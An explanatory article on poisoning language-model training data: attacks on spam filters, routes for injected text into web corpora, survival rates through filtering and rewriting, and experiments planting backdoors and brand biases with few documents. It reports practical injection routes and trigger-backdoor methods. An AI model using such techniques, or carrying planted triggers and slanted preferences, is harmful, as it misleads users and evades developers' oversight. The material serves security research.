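# Data poisoning by injected text, and why poisoned language models look neutral

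## What data poisoning is and where the idea came from

Data poisoning means deliberately adding unwanted examples to a machine-learning system's training data in order to change what the trained system does. A language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learns from a training corpus that can contain trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words). Software collects most of this text from the web, and no team of people could read it all. Almost anyone can publish on the web and so try to get text into a corpus. Much of the concern about poisoning is therefore about injected spam, which is unwanted text that someone publishes in bulk on their own sites or on other people's pages.

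The idea of data poisoning is older than chatbots. Researchers first worked it out on computer-security tools and email filters, where some of the distinctions that matter for chatbots were already visible.

### How a language model learns

*Large Language Models as Search Engines* (Sadeddine, Maxwell and colleagues, 2025) defines a language model as a probability distribution over sequences of words. Given any stretch of text, the model outputs a probability for each token that could come next. Training improves these predictions. The training program takes a passage from the corpus, compares the model's probabilities with the token that actually comes next, and computes the loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to that token. A probability of 50% gives a loss of 0.69, and a probability of 1% gives a loss of 4.6. The program then adjusts the model's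 parameters, the billions of numbers inside it, in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats the process with the next passage.

That calculation doesn't depend on whether a sentence is true or who paid for it, so it works the same way on a planted product review as on an honest one.

This stage produces a base model, which can continue a text but makes a poor assistant. It may respond to a question with more questions, for example. In post-training, developers turn it into a usable assistant by tuning it on examples of good answers and then, usually, on human judgements of which answers are better. This tuning gives a chatbot its helpful manner and its refusals. Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, point out that companies often check their post-training data by hand, while the web corpus is too big to verify. An outsider with no access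 to a company's systems therefore has a better chance of poisoning the corpus than the post-training data.

Web pages can also affect a chatbot's answers through retrieval, which is separate from training. Many chatbots search the web when a user asks a question, paste the pages they find into the prompt, and generate an answer from them, without changing the model's parameters. A page published this morning can affect an answer this afternoon, and its influence ends when the search stops returning it. Through training, the same page can affect only models whose developers collect it before training, but deleting it afterwards doesn't change those models. People often confuse retrieval with training, which makes it harder to interpret evidence about real campaigns such as the Pravda network, a group of pro-Kremlin news sites.

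### The mixture formula

Suppose that developers meant to train on a clean corpus D and that somebody has slipped a body of poison P into it. The corpus they really use is the mixture

D′ = (1 − ε)D + εP

where D′ is the poisoned corpus and ε (the Greek letter epsilon) is the poison rate, the share of D′ that is poison. The formula describes a lottery. Draw a piece of text at random from D′, and with probability ε it is the poisoner's. If the clean corpus holds N documents and the poisoner adds n more, then ε = n/(N + n).

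Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, use the same formula with different letters and write out what it does to training. The average loss splits in the same proportions:

L′ = (1 − ε)L(D) + εL(P)

Here L(D) is the loss on clean text and L(P) is the loss on poison. Training lowers the sum. The first term keeps the model near its old predictions on subjects the clean corpus covers well, but does little to counteract the second term on subjects it barely covers, however small ε is. So the poison rate for a whole corpus poorly predicts the effect on one narrow subject.

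The unit of measurement also matters. Zhang and colleagues count tokens, and their usual budget of ε = 0.1% is one billion poisoned tokens per trillion in the corpus. Other researchers count documents, and an experiment on email showed that the two figures can be very different.

### From spam filters to chatbots

NIST (2025), the US standards institute, traces the first poisoning attacks to computer security. A 2006 attack targeted software that generated signatures for detecting worms (self-spreading malicious programs), and a 2008 attack targeted spam filters. The spam filter attack is closer to today's problem because the poison was ordinary words.

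The 2008 work was by Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*. Their target was SpamBayes, a free filter with more than 700,000 downloads. SpamBayes learns from messages labelled as spam or legitimate, and gives each word a score:

score = s / (s + h)

In this formula, s is the share of spam messages that contain the word, and h is the share of legitimate messages that contain it. A word with a score near 1 indicates spam. The filter smooths these scores, combines up to 150 of the most informative ones into a single score for the message, and classifies it as legitimate, spam or unsure.

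Nelson and colleagues assumed that an attacker could only send email, which the victim's filter would later use for training with the correct label, "spam". Each attack message contained either a whole English dictionary of 98,568 words or the 90,000 most common words from Usenet, an old network of discussion groups. After training on these messages, the filter began to treat everyday words as evidence of spam.

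A made-up example shows how strong the effect can be. Suppose a filter is trained on 5,000 spam and 5,000 legitimate messages. The word "meeting" appears in 500 of the legitimate messages and 50 of the spam, so its spam score, before smoothing, is 0.09. The rarer word "tender" appears in 20 legitimate messages and 2 spam, so its score is also 0.09. Adding 101 attack messages that contain both words raises the score for "meeting" to only 0.23, but raises the score for "tender" to 0.83, making it strong evidence of spam. A language model does not keep a table of word counts, so these figures do not carry over exactly. But as the mixture formula suggested, a small amount of poison has the most effect where there is little other data to learn from.

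In the experiment, which used 10,000 training messages, the Usenet version of the attack made the filter misclassify 36% of legitimate mail when the attacker controlled 1% of the training messages. Most users would switch off a filter like that, and the spammer's advertisements would then get through.

That 1% figure makes the attack look smaller than it was, as Nelson and colleagues noted, because a message that contains a dictionary is very long. At 204 attack messages, or 2% of the total, the Usenet attack contained about 6.4 times as many tokens as the whole original dataset, so roughly 86% of all the tokens were poison.

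They also tested a narrower attack. Suppose a contractor wants to keep a customer from seeing a rival's bid. The contractor sends the customer spam containing words the bid is likely to use, such as the rival's name and products. With 300 attack messages aimed at an inbox of 5,000, and only 30% of the target's words guessed correctly, this focused attack changed the classification of 60% of the target emails.

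The defence tested against both attacks now looks like the part of the work that best anticipated what came later. It measured how much each new message damaged the filter's accuracy on a sample of ordinary mail, and threw out the harmful ones. It caught every dictionary message, with no false alarms among 120 ordinary spam messages. But it could not detect the focused attack at all, because that attack affects how the filter treats one future email, which is not in the sample.

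Four years later, Biggio, Nelson and Laskov (2012), in *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*, showed how much damage an attacker could do by calculating the poisoned examples rather than relying on their quantity. A support vector machine is a classifier that learns a boundary between two groups of examples, in this case images of two different handwritten digits. Biggio and colleagues took an image of one digit, gave it the other digit's label, and altered it step by step in the direction that most increased the classifier's errors. In the runs they reported, adding a single such image to a training set of 100 raised the error rate from 2–5% to 15–20%. This figure is a worst case, because they gave their attacker full knowledge of the training data and the algorithm, an assumption they called generally unrealistic.

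The general public learned of the idea through Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter on 23 March 2016 and designed to learn from its conversations. Some users sent it racist and sexist messages, Tay began to post similar ones, and Microsoft shut it down within 16 hours. Tay is a weaker example of data poisoning than its reputation suggests, because many of the worst posts came from users who told it to "repeat after me", and a program can repeat a sentence without learning anything from it.

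One percent of a web corpus would be an enormous amount of text, and for years that made poisoning seem less worrying. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) weakened that reassurance in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, where they planted a working backdoor with 250 documents, or 0.00016% of the training tokens of their largest model.

### What a poisoner may be after

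Fendley, Staley and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models*, found that some researchers use "poisoning" only for tampering with data, while others include tampering with the training procedure. Someone who can only publish text is limited to tampering with data. Data poisoners can have quite different aims, and results about one aim do not necessarily hold for another.

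One aim of poisoning is to make a model worse. If somebody flooded gardening forums with scrambled planting advice, and a later model gave everybody muddled answers about tomatoes, that would be poisoning of this kind. The dictionary attack on SpamBayes was a real example. Halder and colleagues studied the general case by training pairs of models, one clean and one poisoned, and comparing them on clean text. Their theory assumes an idealised case where the loss is smooth and the clean model sits at a minimum. Near that minimum the loss is almost flat, so the parameters shift in proportion to the amount of poison, ε, while the loss on clean text rises only with ε². With a tenth of the poison, the parameters shift a tenth as far, but the loss rises only a hundredth as much. Their training runs departed from this square law, with an exponent that was not a whole number and that changed with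 model size and training time. The theory therefore explains why a modest shift can leave overall quality looking fine, but it doesn't predict how much quality a real model will lose.

A second aim is to plant a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger. *Gaperon* (2025) describes a family of English and French models whose developers trained them to switch languages when the input contained a particular string of characters, as a harmless test case for other researchers. Each poisoned sample appeared only once among trillions of training tokens, and the trigger still switched the language with a high success rate. Standard tests can easily miss a backdoor because they do not contain the trigger. When Zhang and colleagues trained models to produce gibberish on a trigger phrase, the poisoned models were indistinguishable from clean ones whenever the phrase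 was absent.

Planting a preference bias is the third aim, and the one most relevant to neutrality. Zhang and colleagues' example is a model that always rates HP printers above Epson printers. The attack needs no trigger phrase, so anybody who asks about printers gets the slanted answer, without any contact with the poisoner. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, describe this attacker as someone who reaches people through the language models they will use in future. Zhang and colleagues put false facts in the same category, such as the claim that the Yangtze is longer than the Nile. Anyone can check that claim in an atlas, but it is much harder to show that an opinion about printers is wrong, let alone that somebody planted it.

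The categories can overlap. Graf and colleagues mention an attacker who makes a model produce nonsense whenever certain phrases come up, so that users can learn nothing useful about those topics. This attack uses a backdoor for sabotage, and it might well serve one side of a dispute. Still, a backdoor stays hidden because its trigger is rare, whereas a preference bias appears openly in answers that look like any others.

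### What people mean by a neutral answer

People who call a chatbot's answer neutral may mean several things. Often they mean that its tone is calm and polite, with no slogans or insults. They may also mean that the model behaves normally on every other subject, so nothing about it arouses suspicion. The most demanding sense is even treatment, in which the model applies the same standards to each side and would reach the same verdict if the sides changed places. An answer has apparent neutrality if it seems to take no side, whether or not the model favors one. A calm tone and normal behavior on other subjects are enough to create that impression.

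Suppose a shopper asks a chatbot to choose between two invented kettle makers, Tarrow and Belvane. Independent tests rate the two equally, and owners complain about both at the same rate. The chatbot answers, "Both brands make good kettles, and the right choice depends on your needs. Some Belvane owners have reported leaking lids. Tarrow is known for its reliability, so it is the safer choice for most homes."

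The answer's tone is faultless, and the same chatbot explains mortgages correctly, writes decent birthday poems, and describes toasters fairly. But the answer mentions complaints about only one maker, although both have them, and recommends the other on that basis. If the shopper gave the model two product descriptions and then swapped the brand names, it would prefer Tarrow both times. The shopper sees only one answer and has no reason to try the swap.

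Graf and colleagues used the swap to measure which company a poisoned model favoured. For pairs of real companies, including Boeing and Airbus, they took 20 statements that had not appeared in the poison, each favouring one company, and made a copy of each with the two names exchanged. They then checked which version the model rated as more likely. A score of 100% means that the model always gave the higher rating to the version favouring the poisoner's chosen company, and 0% means that it always gave it to the version favouring the rival.

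However, a model can treat Belvane and Tarrow evenly without scoring 50%. If Belvane's lids really did leak more often, a fair answer would mention it and recommend Tarrow. A lopsided score also doesn't prove that anybody planted text, since honest reviewers have favourites too, and a model can pick those up from a clean corpus. To isolate the effect of the poison, Zhang and colleagues compared each poisoned model with an otherwise similar model trained without it. Somebody using a commercial chatbot has no such comparison model.

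## How injected text gets into a training corpus

Until 2023, most research on data poisoning assumed that an attacker could change the training data, and studied the effects. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) examined whether an outsider with little money could get anything into a large dataset at all. They found two ways, one through expired domain names and one through Wikipedia.

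### Expired domains and Wikipedia snapshots

The first weakness came from the way researchers share image datasets. Because of copyright and storage costs, the makers of a dataset often publish only a list of web addresses with a caption for each image. Users download the images themselves, sometimes years later. By then some of the domain names have expired, and whoever buys one decides which image later users receive under the old caption.

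At 2023 prices, an attacker spending $60 a year on expired domains could have controlled at least 0.01% of LAION-400M, a list of roughly 400 million images, or of the larger COYO-700M. For LAION-400M, that is about 40,000 images. With $1,000, the attacker could have controlled at least 0.05% of LAION-400M and 0.10% of COYO-700M. Older datasets were generally more exposed because more of their domains had expired, but Carlini and colleagues found that $1,000 would already buy control of 0.1% of COYO-700M on the day of its release, because it had taken nearly a year to collect.

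To find out whether anyone still downloaded these datasets, the researchers bought a few expired domains from each and counted the requests. They served no images, but over six months they logged more than 800 downloads that a real attacker could have poisoned. They also searched two datasets for domains that had changed owners and then returned different images. They found no malicious cases; the closest match was a domain reseller that answered every request with an advertisement.

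The second weakness was in Wikipedia's snapshots, the complete copies that developers use for training because Wikipedia forbids crawling the live site. A snapshot preserves whatever an article contains when it is copied, so a malicious edit can remain there even though volunteers usually undo vandalism on the live site within minutes. Carlini and colleagues made no edits themselves, but estimated from the public edit history that an attacker could have got malicious edits into 6.5% of the articles in an English snapshot. They expected a real attacker to achieve less, because Wikipedia limits rapid editing and blocks offenders. Their estimates for other languages ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%.

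Dataset makers have since fixed part of the problem. Carlini and colleagues recommended publishing a cryptographic hash for each image, a short code computed from the file, which changes if the file is altered. A user's software can then discard any image that doesn't match its hash. Six datasets added hashes, four of them from LAION, a non-profit that publishes open datasets. *Releasing Re-LAION-5B* (LAION, 2024) describes also comparing the hashes with lists from child-protection organisations to remove 2,236 links to suspected abuse images.

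Hash checks also reject many harmless images, though, because websites often resize or re-encode them. Of the 3.3 million images in one 2018 dataset, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. A user who kept only the matching images would lose two thirds of the dataset. Three large datasets that came out after the first version of the study had no hashes.

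For Wikipedia, Carlini and colleagues suggested copying the articles in random order, or holding each snapshot back for a day to include trusted editors' corrections. In January 2026, Wikimedia, the foundation behind Wikipedia, cut its snapshots from two a month to one and introduced a more stable export system, according to Wikimedia Phabricator's *Publish Dumps 2 to dumps.wikimedia.org and provide only monthly dumps* (2026), an entry in its engineering task tracker. It apparently made these changes for other reasons, since the engineers discuss neither remedy there. Fewer snapshots give a vandal fewer chances, but an edit that gets into one still stays in it. The new system's checksums, described in Wikimedia Phabricator's *Implement the data layout, UI, and documentation for the XML file export* (2025), confirm that a file has arrived intact but don't detect vandalism in it.

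### From crawl to corpus

Chatbot developers get much of their text from Common Crawl, a non-profit that regularly copies billions of web pages and publishes the copies. Buying a domain after its pages have been copied does not change those copies, so an injector has to get text onto a page before the crawler visits. The page then has to pass the developers' filters.

*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) gives an unusually complete account of such filtering. Olmo 3 is a family of open language models from the Allen Institute for AI in the US. About 76% of the tokens in its training corpus, Dolma 3, come from Common Crawl. The table shows how many web documents remained after each stage of filtering.

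| Stage | Web documents left |
|---|---|
| Initial collection from Common Crawl | 252.6 billion |
| After rule-based and language filters | 38.8 billion |
| After removal of exact copies | 12.8 billion |
| After removal of near-copies | 9.8 billion |
| After removal of repeated passages | 9.7 billion |
| Final training mix, selected by topic and quality | 3.15 billion |

The final mix is about one eightieth the size of the initial collection, although many of the removed documents were copies of pages that were kept. So finding a page in Common Crawl, whether from the Pravda network or any other site, is weak evidence that any model trained on it.

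The first step is **crawling**, in which a program called a crawler follows links and saves the pages it reaches. Website owners can block crawlers or ask them to stay away, so part of the web is never collected.

A saved web page contains a lot of code, so a **text extraction** tool keeps the main text and drops menus, buttons and layout instructions. Because there is no exact line between main text and clutter, the choice of tool changes the corpus. *AICC* (2025) describes a test in which two corpora that differed only in their extraction tool contained 372 billion and 317 billion tokens after identical filtering.

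**Rule-based filters** apply tests that take little compute and don't require understanding the text. Olmo 3's developers blocked addresses on a list of spam and adult sites. They also dropped pages that were very short or very long, had too many symbols, were highly repetitive or contained common spam phrases. These rules catch typical email spam but not a fluent paragraph praising a printer.

The developers wanted an English corpus, so the language filter uses a small classifier to guess the language of each page and drops those it doesn't classify as English.

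**Removing duplicates** makes training more efficient, because a model gains little from training on the same page many times. It also limits bulk injection more than any other step. Exact copies made up 67% of the documents that had passed the earlier filters. If somebody publishes one article on a thousand sites and changes only the headers and footers, the pipeline is likely to keep one copy. It is unlikely to remove a thousand differently worded articles that make the same claim, because the software compares wording, not meaning. Among near-copies, it keeps the most recent, so if someone adds a comment to a page between two crawls, the version with the comment may enter the corpus.

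**The quality classifier** scores each remaining page by how closely it resembles examples of good text. For Olmo 3, the good examples were mainly chatbot conversations and answers to questions, and the bad examples were a sample of web pages. A page can therefore score highly by looking like a helpful answer, even if it is false. In one of Graf and colleagues' tests, a page with a planted comment claiming that gravity does not exist in Australia scored about 300 times the threshold for its topic.

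The last step, selection, can also repeat text. Ettinger and colleagues sorted the pages into 24 topics and 20 levels of quality, then decided how often to use each group. In one of their examples, they discard the bottom 40% of pages and use the top 5% seven times. Any text injected into a top-rated page would be repeated with it.

### How often a planted comment survives

Graf and colleagues measured how much injected text would get through these steps. They chose public comment sections, where strangers can add words to a page that somebody else owns. A comment also has an advantage over a spam site, because it sits under an article that may pass the filters on its own merits. Their method, HALFLIFE, multiplies three probabilities:

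P(include) = P(injectable) × P(captured) × P(not filtered)

P(include) is the chance that an attempt to plant text on a randomly chosen page gets that text into the corpus. P(injectable) is the chance that the page accepts text from outsiders. P(captured) is the chance that text planted on such a page survives crawling and extraction, and P(not filtered) is the chance that a page whose planted text has survived both steps passes the filters.

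Graf and colleagues scanned 181,857 pages from a recent Common Crawl release and found comment sections on 3.4% of them. To test how often text extraction keeps comments, they took saved copies of pages with comments, replaced the real comments with planted questions and answers averaging 37.5 words, and ran the extraction tool used for Dolma 3. The tool kept the planted text 71.9% of the time.

They then applied Dolma 3's filters in order. The rule-based filters passed 28.8% of the pages, the English filter passed 40.4% of what was left, and the quality filter passed 47.1% of the remainder. Multiplying these gives 5.5% for the third probability. The whole estimate is therefore

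0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or 0.13%

In their introduction Graf and colleagues give the figure as 0.15%, without explaining the difference.

Souly and colleagues planted their backdoor with 250 documents. At a rate of 0.13%, an attacker would have to try roughly 190,000 pages to get that many into the corpus. Only about 6,500 of those pages would have a comment section, which makes the task smaller than it sounds.

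But the share of pages where a stranger can post is probably lower than 3.4%. In a separate count of 372,883 pages with comment sections, Graf and colleagues found that only 84,429, or 23%, accepted comments without an account. If an attacker could post only on those pages, the inclusion rate would fall to about 0.03%, and the attacker would need about 820,000 attempts to place 250 documents.

The filters did little to distinguish poisoned pages from clean ones. Graf and colleagues found that 7.2% of the pages passed with their original comments and 5.5% with the injected ones, a difference they did not consider significant. Most of the pages that failed would have failed anyway, many because they were not in English, and a developer building a multilingual corpus would keep many of those. Graf and colleagues also had GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, revise the comments over several rounds, but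 this did not significantly improve survival. That makes sense if a comment's survival depends mostly on the page around it, which is why they propose filtering comments separately from articles.

They compare their 0.13% with Wikipedia's share of the documents in the pool behind Dolma 3, which is only 0.067%. The comparison is of limited use because the two figures measure different things. Wikipedia's figure is a share of the documents already in the pool, while 0.13% is a success rate per attempt, so an attacker would have to try every page in Common Crawl to affect documents on that scale. Wikipedia's share also depends on the stage at which it is measured. By Ettinger and colleagues' figures, Wikipedia and its sister project Wikibooks make up 0.067% of the documents in the pool but 0.11% of those in the final training mix. A better reason to worry about comments is that nobody monitors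 the whole web the way Wikipedia's editors monitor Wikipedia.

All these figures come from simulations. Graf and colleagues tested posting on private installations of WordPress, which runs 85% of the pages with comments, and posted nothing on live websites. Their installations were set to allow anonymous comments. Real sites may have moderators and spam filters that leave no trace in a saved page, so the true rate could be much lower.

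The estimate also depends on a single open pipeline. *FLUX* (2026) describes the core design of Common Crawl pipelines as largely homogeneous, which is some reason to expect similar results elsewhere, but differences in detail could change the number a lot. Rule-based filters removed 71% of the comment pages in Graf and colleagues' test. Yet Nvidia found that it could skip such rules for pages its classifiers had already selected for its Nemotron-CC corpus, according to *Blu-WERP (Web Extraction and Refinement Pipeline)* (2025). *The Common Pile v0.1* (2025) describes filtering its web text with a quality classifier whose threshold is so low that it removes only the noisiest pages. The leading AI companies do not publish their full filters, and their crawlers may collect different pages from Common Crawl's, so nobody outside those companies can work out the equivalent figure for their chatbots.

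### Why advertisements failed

Graf and colleagues applied HALFLIFE to programmatic advertisements, which advertising networks place on pages automatically, and found them useless for poisoning text, even though advertisements look like an easier way to put words on other people's websites because anyone can pay for them.

Pages saved by Common Crawl usually lack the advertisements a visitor would see, because Common Crawl saves each page as the website's server sends it, before a browser would run the code that fetches them. Graf and colleagues examined more than a million advertising slots on 330,567 saved pages. They found that 92.9% of the slots were empty placeholders and none contained a text advertisement.

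Some crawlers run the code, so the study reloaded 10,000 of the pages with one of them. Most of the slots then filled, but 75.9% held a frame from another website, whose contents the browser keeps separate from the page. Another 5.6% contained ordinary text, but all of it was either Google's automatic topic suggestions or stray code, rather than anything an advertiser had written.

Graf and colleagues left out sponsored articles, which a site's owner approves and publishes in the same form as its other articles. A crawler would presumably save them like any other page on the site, so the negative result does not apply to them.

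### What survives rewriting

Some developers also have a language model rewrite web pages before training. Good web text is limited, and rewriting can turn a rambling page into something a model learns from more easily, such as a table, a tutorial or a passage in the style of Wikipedia. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues, 2026) reports that the makers of Nemotron-CC rephrased two trillion tokens in this way. *Rewriting Scaling Laws for Synthetic Data with Compute and Data Constraints* (Roberts, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) calls rewrites a standard ingredient of training corpora. In its experiments with plentiful natural text, the best share of rewrites for general web text rose with computing power, to 32% in the largest setting. Developers can also make synthetic text from public discussions. Olmo 3's developers included 5.9 billion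 tokens of synthetic questions and answers based on Reddit in a later stage of its training.

Graf and colleagues tested how this step affects poison. For each of four attacks, they took between 257 and 310 poisoned pages that had passed the earlier filters and had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, paraphrase them in the style of Wikipedia. Crude poison almost disappeared. Random characters placed after a trigger phrase survived in 1.2% of pages, and word-for-word repetition of an instruction in 1.0%. In a third attack, which paired a trigger with harmful answers, the answers survived in 70.0% of pages but the trigger in only 6.7%, so few pages would have kept the whole backdoor.

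Rewriting removed nearly all the gibberish, but planted claims that one company was better than another survived in 65.3% of pages. If a developer trained only on rewritten pages, and the two rates can simply be multiplied, the chance of inclusion for such a claim would fall only from 0.13% to about 0.09%.

Rewriting is meant to change a text's wording and keep its meaning. *RePro* (2025), for example, describes a rewriting model trained with an explicit reward for preserving the original meaning. A backdoor usually depends on an exact string of characters, which rewriting can break, but a preference bias can survive any paraphrase that repeats the claim. *AFCS* (2026) warns that rewriting is likely to preserve prominent names and headline events and to lose secondary details, so a claim made in passing is probably less likely to survive than a page's main point.

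Rewriting may not clean the whole corpus, either, because developers often train on rewrites alongside the original pages. In Niklaus and colleagues' standard setup, each supplied half of the tokens. Gibberish that vanished from the rewrite could still be in the original. Some developers also rewrite low-quality pages instead of throwing them away, which could bring back injected text that the quality filter had removed.

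A rewritten claim may also be harder to recognise as promotion. One of the answers Graf and colleagues planted was that Boeing's "superior support solidifies" its lead over Airbus, which reads like a sales brochure. They did not measure how the paraphrases sounded, but they told the model to write sentences like those on Wikipedia. If it did, the surviving claims lost some of their sales talk before training began.

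## How a small amount of injected text changes a model

Even a successful poisoner controls very little of a training corpus. The final mix for Olmo 3 contained 3.15 billion web documents, so 250 planted pages would make up about 0.000008% of it. But those pages may be a large part of the training text on a narrow subject, because nearly all of the other documents are about other things.

### The share of text on one subject

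Suppose a corpus contains 400 pages about a little-known product, and 160 of them (40%) are favourable. If somebody adds 250 favourable pages, the favourable share rises to 63% (410 of 650). For a famous product with 400,000 pages, 160,000 of them favourable, the same 250 pages would raise the share from 40% to only 40.04%.

In general, if a subject has N pages, F of them favourable, then adding n favourable pages gives

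new share = (F + n) / (N + n)

The table applies this formula to products of different fame, each starting from a favourable share of 40%.

| Pages about the product | Favourable share after adding 250 pages | Added pages needed to reach 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 400 | 63% | 80 |
| 4,000 | 43.5% | 800 |
| 40,000 | 40.4% | 8,000 |
| 400,000 | 40.04% | 80,000 |

Training pushes a model towards these shares. Suppose that every page about the product contains the words "Overall, this product is", followed by either "good" or "bad", and that a share p of the pages have "good". If the model gives "good" a probability of q, its average loss on that word is

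−p ln q − (1 − p) ln(1 − q)

The average loss is smallest when q equals p. After the 250 pages are added, a model that still gave "good" a probability of 40% would have an average loss of 0.77. Raising that probability to 63% would reduce the loss to 0.66, and training moves the model in that direction.

The change in the answers can be larger than the change in the probability. If the probability of "good" rose from 40% to 63%, a chatbot that always picked the likelier word would switch from always answering "bad" to always answering "good". It would still answer "bad" for the famous product.

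Getting the pages into the corpus is the hard part. Graf and colleagues estimated a 0.13% success rate for planted comments. At that rate, if a comment counted for as much as a page, 80 additions would take about 62,000 attempts and 80,000 would take about 62 million. Small brands, minor politicians and local disputes are therefore much easier targets than Boeing. Chatbots that search the web have a similar weakness in data voids, which are subjects with few reliable pages.

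### Where the counting picture fails

The 63% is not a forecast, because a neural network doesn't keep a tally of good and bad reviews. Its predictions about this product also depend on training text about other products and on the wording of the question. Developers may also repeat the best-rated pages in training, which gives those pages more influence.

How much a model learns from one page also depends on the learning rate, a setting that controls how far each training step moves the parameters. Souly and colleagues tuned GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model, on 1,000 examples, including some poisoned to plant a backdoor. At the highest learning rate they tried, 20 poisoned examples were enough to make the backdoor work more than 80% of the time. At a rate sixteen times lower, reaching that level took 90 poisoned examples. An outside attacker doesn't know or control this setting.

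Adding clean text to a poisoned dataset can strengthen the poison's effect. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) tuned Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, on 600 short exchanges. In each, a user called Michael asked for the name of a bird, and the answer was an American bird name from 1838 that has since gone out of use. They then asked the model general questions, and 8.1% of its answers to Michael sounded as if they came from the nineteenth century. Next they added 20,000 exchanges in which users with other names got bird names still in use today. This reduced the poison from the whole dataset to 3% of it, but the share of old-fashioned answers to Michael rose to 71.9%.

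Clarke and colleagues explain this with a simple regression model. In the poisoned examples, the name Michael and the request for a bird always occur together, so either could account for the old-fashioned style, and training on these examples alone tends to link the style to the request. The clean examples contain the same request without the old names, so training links the style to Michael instead, and the model then also uses it on other subjects when the name appears. The amount of poison still mattered. When they used 100 old bird names instead of 600 with another model, Gemma-3-4b-it, the rate reached only 7.7%.

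The experiment shows that clean text does not always dilute poison, but it does not show that ordinary web text strengthens every planted opinion. The effect was strongest when the clean examples closely matched the poison in task and format, and unrelated text did not produce it on its own. The clean examples also confined the old-fashioned style to Michael, whereas someone planting a preference bias usually wants everyone to see it.

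Sometimes poisoned text doesn't mention its subject, so counting favourable pages can't measure it. In another of their experiments, Clarke and colleagues instructed a model to answer only in German and had it write lists of numbers for Michael. They trained a second copy of the model on 5,000 of these lists, mixed with 100,000 lists from the uninstructed model. The copy then answered 72% of Michael's questions in German, although it had seen no German words in training. *Phantom Transfer* (2026) describes an attempt to make a model favour a chosen target, such as the United Kingdom, by tuning it on 52,000 examples that appear to teach it to be concise. One example is a request to convert Celsius to Fahrenheit.

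### The experiment with 250 documents

Before 2025, researchers who poisoned training corpora usually made the poison a fixed percentage of the corpus, as Zhang and colleagues did. If an attack requires a fixed percentage, an attacker needs more poisoned text for larger models, because developers train larger models on larger corpora. Souly and colleagues instead kept the number of poisoned documents constant as the corpus grew.

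The researchers trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, giving each about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a common rule for using computing power efficiently. They also trained models of the two smallest sizes on half and on double that amount. The training sets ranged from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens, and each contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, scattered at random. They ran every combination three times, for a total of 72 models.

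The researchers wanted the model to write normally until a trigger appeared, and then to produce gibberish. The trigger was a made-up tag that hardly ever occurs elsewhere. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, followed by the trigger and then random tokens.

Souly and colleagues measured gibberish by perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the average loss per token. A perplexity of 100 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among 100 equally likely tokens. They took 300 passages that the models had not trained on, had each model continue them with and without the trigger, and compared the perplexity of the continuations. They counted an attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50, because the text was visibly incoherent by that point.

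The attack failed at every model size with 100 poisoned documents but succeeded at every size with 250, raising perplexity by more than 200 by the end of training. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which was 0.0035% of the standard corpus for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. The attack was no less effective on the largest model, even though the poisoned share of its corpus was more than 20 times smaller.

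The larger models may have learned the backdoor slightly sooner. Charts published by Anthropic, a partner in the study, show the 7-billion- and 13-billion-parameter models producing gibberish after roughly 100 to 125 poisoned documents, while the 600-million-parameter model began after about 150 to 250.

In a second set of experiments, Souly and colleagues tested a different behaviour, switching from English to German after a trigger. To save money, they resumed the training of Pythia, an open model whose developers had released copies from many stages of its training. They varied the poison rate between 0.1% and 5%, and success again depended on how many poisoned examples the model had been trained on. It also made little difference whether Pythia had already been trained on a quarter, half or nearly all of its clean corpus, and four batches made up entirely of poison were enough in each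 case.

But four batches contain about 4,100 examples, far more than 250. Poisoned examples seem to be less effective when they are packed together. Souly and colleagues suggest that a model needs a certain number of separate updates to learn the behaviour, and a batch produces only one update however much poison it contains. So 250 examples worked for one behaviour under one set of conditions, and other backdoors have different thresholds.

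The same pattern appeared in tuning. Souly and colleagues tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples hardly changed the number of poisoned examples they needed. They summarised the results in a fitted formula:

success rate = 0.86 × n^(−0.86^β)

Here n is the size of the dataset and β the number of poisoned examples in it. By this formula, an 80% success rate takes about 30 poisoned examples in a dataset of 1,000 and about 34 in a dataset of 100,000. The researchers warn that slightly different data could have produced a different formula, but the raw results for GPT-3.5-turbo roughly agree with it. In those results, the language-switching backdoor passed 80% with between 50 and 90 poisoned examples, whether the dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples.

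In the Llama runs, the dataset contained one harmful request with no trigger and a refusal for every one with a trigger and an answer. The clean data therefore always supplied the kind of contrast that can strengthen a backdoor. This detail looks more important since the work of Clarke and colleagues.

### Why a rare trigger needs so few documents

The same formula applies to this result and the example of the two products, though they seem to contradict each other. Before the attack, no page in the corpus contains the trigger, so N and F are both zero. Adding 250 pages in which gibberish follows the trigger gives 250/250, or 100%. Doubling the rest of the corpus doesn't change that figure, because none of the new text contains the trigger.

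Clean training therefore does little to counteract the backdoor. It has some effect because the rest of the training data teaches the model to continue sensible text with more sensible text, and the backdoor has to override this. Further training on clean text slowly weakens some backdoors.

A single poisoned document is not enough to teach a model an association, even if it is the only training document that contains the trigger, because one document moves the parameters only slightly. The model has to see enough poisoned documents to learn the association at all. Their share of the text containing the trigger then affects how well the association holds up against competing text. A rare trigger has almost no competing text, so only the number of poisoned documents matters.

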